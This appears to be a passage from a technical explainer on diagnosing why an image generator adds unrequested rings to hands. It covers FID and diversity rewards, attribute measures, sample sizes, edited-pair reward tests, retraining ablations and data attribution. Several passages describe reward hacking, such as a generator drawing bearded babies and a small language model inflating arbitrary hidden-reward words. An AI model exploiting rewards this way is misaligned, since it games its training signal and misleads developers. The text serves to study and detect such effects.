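Two sets with the same average and covariance have an FID of zero even if they differ in other ways. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a bell-shaped distribution and a flat one with matching averages and spreads. FID still detects a change in how common the rings are, because that also changes the average. Let d be the difference a ring makes to the features, and assume the ring's presence is independent of everything else in the picture. If rings go from 20 to 80 per cent of hands, the average moves by 0.6d. The ring's contribution to the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of hands with rings. This is 0.16 in both cases, so the covariance does not change and the FID between the old and new sets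 is exactly 0.36|d|².

Whether anyone would notice depends on d, which is probably small. A ring covers few pixels, and Inception-V3 learned to recognise whole objects and scenes. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for evaluating generated medical images, cites a finding that most standard measures barely respond to local changes such as a distorted tumour boundary. The effect also shrinks if few pictures show hands. With a hand in one picture in 20, the average moves by only 0.03d, and its contribution to the FID is 400 times smaller than if every picture showed a hand.

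Kim and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the ring test. They took two sets of 30,000 portraits from the same collection and gradually added edited faces to one set. The edits gave people either make-up or a fringe. FID and the other standard measures stayed flat, although make-up changes much more of a portrait than a ring does.

Extra jewellery may not even worsen the FID. Kim and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on faces drew more earrings and necklaces with 200 denoising steps than with 50, yet its FID improved slightly, from 12.18 to 11.86. When Lu and colleagues compared the same two settings, the FID worsened from 8.85 to 9.53. A developer could not have inferred from either result that a model was drawing extra jewellery.

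The result also depends on the choice of real pictures. If 30 per cent of the hands in the reference photographs have rings, an increase from 20 to 80 per cent among generated hands raises the average's contribution from 0.01|d|² to 0.25|d|². If the photographs come from jewellery advertisements and 90 per cent of the hands have rings, the same increase lowers it from 0.49|d|² to 0.01|d|², and the generator appears to have improved. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind may not penalise a bias already in the reference data.

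### Rewarding differences within a group

Krea's diversity reward needs no reference photographs. While training the prompt expander, Lee and colleagues generated a group of pictures for each prompt and converted them to lists of numbers with DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. Groups whose pictures differed more received a higher reward. The team tried gradually reducing this reward's weight, but the pictures quickly became less varied once the weight was too small.

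Lee and colleagues do not publish the formula for the diversity score. If it is the average squared distance between two pictures, and a ring again makes an independent difference d, the ring contributes 2p(1 − p)|d|², the same expression as in pairwise voting. The contribution is 0.32|d|² when a fifth of hands have rings, rises to 0.50|d|² when half do, and falls back to 0.32|d|² when four-fifths do. A developer who compared the score before and after the share of hands with rings rose from 20 to 80 per cent would therefore see no change.

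A diversity score is the same whether 80 per cent of hands have rings or 80 per cent are bare. If 80 per cent were bare at the start, the score would drop below its starting value only once rings passed 80 per cent, and then by no more than the ring's small share of the total. Variation in poses, skin tones and backgrounds could easily hide that drop. A diversity reward is useful for preventing a collapse into one house style, which is what Krea wanted it for.

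### Rewarding a whole set of pictures

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, built the comparison with real pictures into training. The difficulty is that FID gives one number for thousands of pictures, while reinforcement learning needs to know which pictures to encourage. Their solution has four steps:

- Generate a reference set of 5,000 pictures, balanced across subjects.
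- Replace 50 of them with new pictures of the same subjects.
- Calculate the FID between the altered set and real photographs, and give the 50 new pictures a reward of minus that number.
- Repeat with other groups of 50, and train on the pictures from the groups that did best.

The software regenerates the reference set every 10 training steps so that the set keeps up with the model. The method reduced the FID of a generator called SiT from 8.30 to 5.77. Because FID was also the reward, a better test is a version of FID that uses a different network's features, which also fell, from 230 to 165. Training the same generator on ImageReward, which scores pictures individually, raised the FID to 34.26. The pictures lost their variety and developed strange rainbow patterns, so FID can detect a collapse on that scale.

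The ring is a harder test. If every picture shows a hand, and 80 per cent of the generated hands have rings compared with 25 per cent of the real ones, a typical group of 50 generated pictures contains 40 rings. A group with only 30 would lower the share in the whole set from 80 to 79.8 per cent and earn a slightly higher reward, all else being equal. Unlike an average of single-picture scores, this reward rises as the share approaches that in the real photographs, so the pressure to remove rings would stop at about 25 per cent. In practice, other differences between groups would often outweigh such a small change, and the reward could only affect rings if the features captured them.

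Li and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which contains photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, rather than on written prompts. To use it against rings, a developer would need real photographs that match prompts about hands and show rings in a sensible share of cases. If the method worked, it would reduce the rings, but no one would learn from it that they had been there.

Training on feature statistics can also lead to reward hacking. Kim and colleagues examined ProjectedGAN, a generator whose training favours matching the features of real pictures. Its FID of 5.45 was better than those of several diffusion models, but it generated images of babies with beards.

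### Measuring one attribute at a time

Kim and colleagues' own measure did respond when they added faces with make-up or a fringe. It uses CLIP to estimate how strongly each attribute on a list is present in every picture, then calculates the KL divergence between the real and generated pictures for each attribute. This shows which attribute changed, which the FID can't do because it is a single number. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version that also examines small regions of the picture, which should suit small objects better, and got the same result.

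The table compares three measures as the share of pictures with rings rises from a base rate of 20 per cent. It assumes that every picture shows a hand, that the old model's pictures serve as the reference and that the attribute measure detects rings perfectly.

| Share of hands with rings | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring's contribution to diversity, in units of \|d\|² | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
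| Change in average features (FID), in units of \|d\|² | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| KL divergence for the attribute "ring" | 0 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 1.54 |

Only the attribute measure would be likely to alert a developer at 80 per cent, because its result for rings does not depend on how little of the picture a ring fills. A real detector would make mistakes and give lower figures. Averaging over 20 attributes would also reduce 0.83 to about 0.04, so a developer would need to check each attribute separately.

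The measure works only if "ring" is on the list. Kim and colleagues suggest building the list automatically, by captioning the real pictures and keeping the most frequent terms. For their portraits, the top 20 included "necklace", "microphone" and "cell phone" but not "earrings", one of the details that became more common with extra denoising steps. A list made this way for pictures of hands would leave out rings if the captions seldom mentioned them.

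## How to find the signal responsible

A developer can trace the rings by measuring how common they are and then changing one suspected cause at a time. The quickest tests take an afternoon, but the most convincing ones involve retraining the generator.

### Measuring the rings

The developer needs to test every checkpoint with the same prompts, which ask for hands without mentioning jewellery or marriage. Examples are "a hand holding a cup" and "a mechanic's hands on an engine". The developer then counts the hands whose fingers are clearly visible and the rings on them. The developer should leave out gloved or half-hidden hands, because counting them as bare would make a change of pose look like a change in jewellery.

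The clock study is a good template for a ring study. Cazzaniga changed only the request for a time, and the AI systems reading the dials agreed on 96 to 97 per cent of them. Cazzaniga also repeated the test on a second platform and released the pictures and raw readings. A ring study could use one set of prompts that doesn't mention rings, another that asks for bare fingers and a third that asks for a ring.

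Detectors make mistakes, but a developer who knows how often can correct for them. If the detector finds a share s of real rings and wrongly reports a ring on a share f of bare hands, then

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

With s = 95 per cent and f = 2 per cent, a reported rate of 16 per cent means a true rate of about 15 per cent. People should label a sample of hands from every checkpoint, because s and f can change between checkpoints. Suppose an early checkpoint draws blurry hands, on which the detector finds only 70 per cent of rings, and a later one draws sharp hands, on which it finds 95 per cent. If both put rings on 20 per cent of hands and f stays at 2 per cent, the reported rate still rises from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent.

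The number of hands depends on the size of the difference. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates and n is the number of hands from each model. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the rates are equal, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when it exists. Telling a rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 takes about 685 hands per model. With the imperfect detector above, it takes about 850. Telling 20 per cent from 80 takes only about 10, so a developer can confirm an obvious habit very quickly but needs a much larger sample to catch it early.

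The formula also assumes that the hands are independent. Hands from the same picture or the same prompt are not, so it is best to use many prompts and count one hand per picture.

### Switching off the prompt expander

The quickest test is to bypass the prompt expander and send the prompts straight to the image model. If the rings disappear, the expander was probably adding them. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends reading the rewritten prompts where the service shows them.

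Turning off the prompt expander can give a misleading result, because an image model trained on long captions may behave differently when it receives a short one. A fairer comparison keeps the expanded prompts and deletes only the mentions of rings. This can miss an indirect cause, such as an expander that never writes "ring" but often turns "a couple" into "a married couple". If rings still appear with the expander off, the image model tends to add them even without it, though the expander may still strengthen that tendency.

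### Counting rings at each training stage

The next step is to count rings at the checkpoints saved after pretraining, fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. A jump between two checkpoints shows which stage caused it, but not which of that stage's many components was responsible.

Some of the rise in rings could come from better-formed hands, so a developer should count rings among well-formed hands separately. If training favours only good form, the rate among those hands stays the same (30 per cent in the invented example of 200 hands). A higher rate means that training favours the ring or something that accompanies it, such as a close-up view.

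Rewards applied later in training can be responsible for a feature even if it was rare early on. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using one arbitrary word. "Copper" appeared in 0.31 per cent of stories at the start and in half of them after 45 training steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16 per cent to 47.7 per cent by step 100. In related tests, the share of answers containing "silver" rose from almost zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. Image generators may change at a different pace, but widely spaced checkpoints could miss the whole transition.

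### Scoring the same hand with and without a ring

A developer can test a reward by editing a ring into or out of a picture and scoring both versions. The average difference in score is the reward's bonus for a ring, δ. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, about 87 pairs are enough to detect a bonus of 0.3 with the same error rates as before. Every reward used in training needs this test, including those for lettering and prompt-following. The bonus could be negative, since Ba and colleagues argue that some reward models score rich detail too low.

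Editing leaves traces, such as slightly smoother skin where the ring used to be, and a reward model may respond to those instead. Editing in both directions helps to separate the two effects. Let A be the average change in score when the developer adds a ring to a bare hand, and R the average change when the developer removes one from a ringed hand. If the traces change the score by the same amount e in both cases, then

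A = δ + e and R = −δ + e, so δ = (A − R) / 2 and e = (A + R) / 2.

If adding a ring raises the score by 0.1 and removing one lowers it by 0.5, the ring itself raises the score by 0.3 and the editing traces lower it by 0.2. A developer who tested only one kind of edit would have estimated the ring's bonus at 0.1 from adding rings or 0.5 from removing them. Adding and removing may not leave equally visible traces, so a developer can also check the effect of the traces by having the software repaint a patch of skin without changing what it shows.

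The size of the bonus matters as much as its sign. In the ideal solution, raising the share of hands with rings from 20 to 83 per cent requires δ/β to be about 3. If β is 0.1 and the total bonus from all rewards is only 0.02, the predicted share is 23 per cent, and the developer should look for another cause. This check is rough because real training only approximates the ideal solution.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to test. The developer can train one on the same pairs or use the method's implicit score. This score measures how much lower the generator's prediction error on a picture is than the reference copy's. Comparing the scores of the ringed and bare versions of a picture shows which the generator learned to favour.

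Human raters can also judge the edited pictures, to show whether the bonus reflects their taste. A bonus of 0.3 corresponds to a true preference of 57 per cent, which takes about 350 votes to detect.

### Comparing ringed and bare outputs

OpenAI's goblin audit compared the scores of unedited answers to the same task with and without the creatures. Comparing unedited images with and without rings in the same way avoids editing traces, but the score difference also includes the effects of anything else that tends to appear with a ring.

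If a reward adds 2 points for a well-formed hand and ignores rings, ringed hands in the invented example score 0.625 points higher on average than bare ones, because 75 per cent of ringed hands are well formed, compared with 43.75 per cent of bare ones. Pairs edited to differ only in the ring would show no difference in score. A gap only in the unedited pictures therefore suggests that the reward favours something that accompanies rings, while a gap in both suggests that it favours the ring itself.

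This comparison needs an early checkpoint, because once 99 per cent of hands have rings, only about one in five groups of 24 pictures includes a bare hand.

### Searching a reward model for unknown preferences

Editing tests only the feature that the developer already suspects. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to search for other features in reward models for text. The method takes 50 preference pairs and proposes explanations for why the model scored one text in each pair above the other. It keeps an explanation if the model's ranking went against a clear human preference and changing the supposed cause in either direction changes the score as predicted.

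A search on that scale could easily miss a ring bonus. If a reward model that detects only rings scored random pairs from the invented example, its preference would contradict the raters' in only about two of the 50 pairs, those with a ringed, malformed hand and a bare, well-formed one. In about two-thirds of the pairs, both hands or neither would have a ring, so the bonus would make no difference. In the rest, the model's preference would match the raters' or break a tie. A developer could look for the bonus more efficiently by selecting pairs in which only one hand has a ring.

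Another approach is to build a reward that people can read. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, trained a vision-language model to answer 61 yes/no questions about a picture, then fitted a weight w to each question using 44,000 human preference pairs. The reward is the sum of the weights of the questions answered "yes":

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁, where x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

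On one benchmark, the readable form agreed with human choices 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 79.8 for PickScore and 83.3 for HPSv2, so it lost little accuracy by being readable.

Xu and colleagues also used the questions to compare preference data with a model trained on that data. They measured how preferred images differed from rejected ones in 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a public preference dataset, and how Stable Diffusion XL's images changed after preference training. Both the data and the trained model showed biases on several of the 18 groups of questions.

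A developer could add "Is there a ring on a hand?" to the list of questions. If winning images have more rings than losing ones, and the generator draws more rings after training on these preferences, the preference data are a likely cause. The weight on the ring question also shows whether rings still predict votes after accounting for the other answers. But a positive weight does not prove that raters like rings, because the ring question keeps some weight if the answers about the hand's form are sometimes wrong.

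### Retraining without one reward

Scoring tests show what a reward favours, but not how it changes the generator. To test that, the developer retrains from the same checkpoint with one reward removed and everything else unchanged, then counts the rings. This shows whether the rings depend on that reward when the others are present. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* instead includes runs with a single reward, which show what each reward can do alone.

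Retraining can also reveal indirect effects. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, although nothing rewarded that word, because the model began telling a different kind of story. Rings could become more common in the same way if a reward favoured formal portraits. Adding a ring to a finished picture might not change its score, but retraining without the reward would make rings less common.

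Removing one reward at a time can fail to identify the cause when either of two rewards is enough to produce the feature. Suppose 20 per cent of generated hands have a ring without either reward, and each reward adds 3 to the log odds of a ring. With both rewards, 99 per cent of hands have one. Removing either reward only lowers the rate to 83 per cent, so a developer may conclude that neither matters much. Removing both brings it back to 20 per cent. Testing every combination of four rewards, the number Krea 2 used, takes 16 training runs.

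The effect of one reward also depends on the others. In Prime Intellect's "silver" experiments, the word "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 77 steps when the model could steadily improve its score on seven checks. When the model earned nothing unless it passed every check, it rarely succeeded, and "silver" reached half of the answers after only 38 steps. Removing one reward can therefore strengthen another's effect, so a rise in rings after removing the prompt-following reward would not show that this reward had been penalising them.

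Each combination should also have several runs with different random seeds. Comparing 685 hands per model can show whether two finished models differ, but two runs with identical settings might also differ. Prime Intellect's example cost 64 cents and took half an hour, but repeating the post-training of a commercial image generator costs far more, so developers may have to test a smaller model and hope that it behaves like the large one.

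### Searching and attributing the training data

If the rings were already common after pretraining or fine-tuning, the developer should run a ring detector on the training images, since it will find rings that the captions leave out. The developer should then calculate the share of clearly visible hands with a ring, separately for each source of data. A fine-tuning set in which 70 per cent of hands have rings would be an obvious suspect, but that share does not measure how much those pictures influenced the generator.

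Data attribution tries to measure that influence. In principle, the influence of a training picture is the difference between the model's behaviour with and without it. Since nobody can retrain a model once for every picture, many methods use an approximation called an influence function:

influence of picture i ≈ gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ describes how training on picture i pushes the weights, and gᵥ describes which weight changes would alter the behaviour in question. The matrix H measures how sharply the training error curves in each direction, and its inverse adjusts for this. The influence is large when gᵢ and gᵥ point in similar directions after this adjustment.

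Accurately ranking training pictures by their influence on a generated picture takes a lot of computation. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) used a slow method that needed 2.28 hours to rank about 100,000 training pictures for one generated picture. They then trained a fast method to imitate those rankings, which it does in 18.7 milliseconds. To check each method, they removed the 4,000 pictures it ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its error on the generated picture rose. The error rose by 0.0107 with the slow method, 0.0094 with the fast one and 0.0035 when the removed pictures were chosen at random. They could not repeat this check on Stable Diffusion because retraining it would have cost too much.

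*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check. For each generated image tested, the researchers removed the top 2 per cent of training pictures, retrained the model, and generated the image again from the same noise. A score of 0.5 means that the images changed no more than after random removal, and 1 means perfect separation from random removal. On a text-to-image model, their method scored 0.783, while removing the pictures that looked most similar scored 0.731. This advantage was modest, but it was much larger on two simpler datasets.

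These methods explain a whole picture, but a ring is only a tiny part of one. In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) isolate one concept by comparing the model's predictions for a prompt with and without it. They tested this on faces, after removing every smiling man with glasses from the training set. When the model still drew one, an average of 100 per cent of the ten training pictures ranked highest for "eyeglasses" showed glasses, compared with 70 per cent for an earlier method. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the network's internal activity instead. Their model learned from blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then drew red triangles. When they asked about shape, about 92 per cent of the ten highest-ranked training pictures had the right shape, and when they asked about colour, 94 per cent had the right colour.

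Both tests measure whether the method finds pictures that contain the concept. They don't show that those pictures caused the generator to draw it. Unrequested rings are also difficult to trace, because comparing "a hand with a ring" with "a hand" may find the pictures that taught the generator what the word "ring" means. The developer needs the pictures that taught it to draw rings when the prompt doesn't mention them, and the captions of those pictures probably don't mention rings either.

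### A false correlation traced to one hospital

The closest published case to a successful ring diagnosis concerns skin cancer. In *SurrogateSHAP*, Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on skin images from ten hospitals. Two classifiers then estimated the patient's sex and whether melanoma was present in each generated image. The estimates had a correlation of 0.21, but ideally it would have been close to zero.

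To find the source, Lu and colleagues calculated each hospital's Shapley value, which is the average change in the correlation when that hospital's data are added to the data from a group of other hospitals, over all possible groups. This gives credit to sources that matter only in combination. For the two rewards that each add 3 to the log odds of a ring, the same calculation would attribute to each 39.5 points of the rise from 20 to 99 per cent.

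Training a model on every group would be impractical. Lu and colleagues instead used the finished model to generate pictures from only the prompts associated with a group, then fitted a second model to predict the results for untested groups. The hospital with the highest value had many images with visible hair, which is associated with male patients, and dark pigmentation, which is associated with melanoma. When they retrained without that hospital, the correlation fell to almost zero. Removing the more obvious choice, the hospital whose own labels had the strongest link between sex and melanoma, only cut the correlation by about half, to 0.11, so that hospital may also have contributed.

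In a separate test on paintings by 258 artists, Lu and colleagues predicted how leaving out half of the artists would affect the average aesthetic score. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the results of actual training. Several older gradient-based methods, which estimate influence from single pictures, had correlations slightly below zero. Even the best method would only give a developer a list of possible causes to test by retraining.

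The Shapley approach suits rings because it can explain a rate across many pictures. A developer could treat each photo agency or fine-tuning collection as a contributor and use the share of hands with rings as the quantity to explain. The shortcut is less suitable because it assumes that removing one source barely changes what the model draws for prompts associated with the others. If wedding photographs taught the model to put rings on hands holding cups, that assumption fails for the effect the developer is investigating.

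### Why the answer may stay unclear

A reward can favour rings without being their main cause. Suppose fine-tuning has already put rings on 83 per cent of hands, and a reward then adds a bonus of 0.3 for rings, with β = 1. The rate rises only to 87 per cent. The edited pairs would reveal the bonus, but removing the reward would leave nearly all the rings.

A reward can also be one cause among several. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made language models react more strongly to irrelevant demographic details, partly because the reward model reacted to them. The reward may also only partly explain the rings, and a developer who stops at the first positive test could miss the other causes.

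Synthetic data can hide a cause that originated in an earlier model. If a developer fine-tunes a new generator on pictures from its predecessor, the rings appear during fine-tuning and attribution identifies those pictures as the source. Both results are correct, but the pictures may contain rings because of a reward used on the old model. The developer can't trace the rings back to that reward without a record of where each picture came from and which rewards shaped the model that made it.

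Outsiders can do much less. They can count rings in finished models' pictures, try prompts that ask for bare fingers, and score edited pairs with public reward models, but a company's private reward model may behave differently. They also can't compare checkpoints that a company hasn't released. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches of generated and training pictures without using the model. This suits an object as small as a ring, but outsiders would still need the training pictures, and a matching patch is better evidence of resemblance than of influence.

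### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results to expect if the rings have a single cause. "Preference signal" means the preference pairs and any reward model trained on them. Mixed results would suggest several causes.

| Explanation | When rings become common | With the expander off | Preference reward for adding a ring | Raters' choice between edited versions | Retraining without the preference signal |
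|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs and their captions | Pretraining | Rings remain | About zero | Even split | Rings remain |
| Hand-picked fine-tuning pictures | Supervised fine-tuning | Rings remain | About zero | Even split | Rings remain |
| Raters like rings | Preference optimisation or reinforcement learning | Rings remain | Positive | Ringed version wins | Rings fall to the earlier rate |
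| The reward model learned a spurious correlation | Preference optimisation or reinforcement learning | Rings remain | Positive | Even split | Rings fall to the earlier rate |
| Rings accompany better-formed hands | Whenever hands improve, with no rise among well-formed hands | Rings remain | About zero, although unedited ringed hands score higher | Even split | Rings fall if hands get worse |
| Prompt expander | Only with the expander on | Rings fall | About zero | Even split | Rings remain, unless the signal also trained the expander |
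| Pictures from an earlier model | The stage that used those pictures | Rings remain | About zero | Even split | Rings remain |
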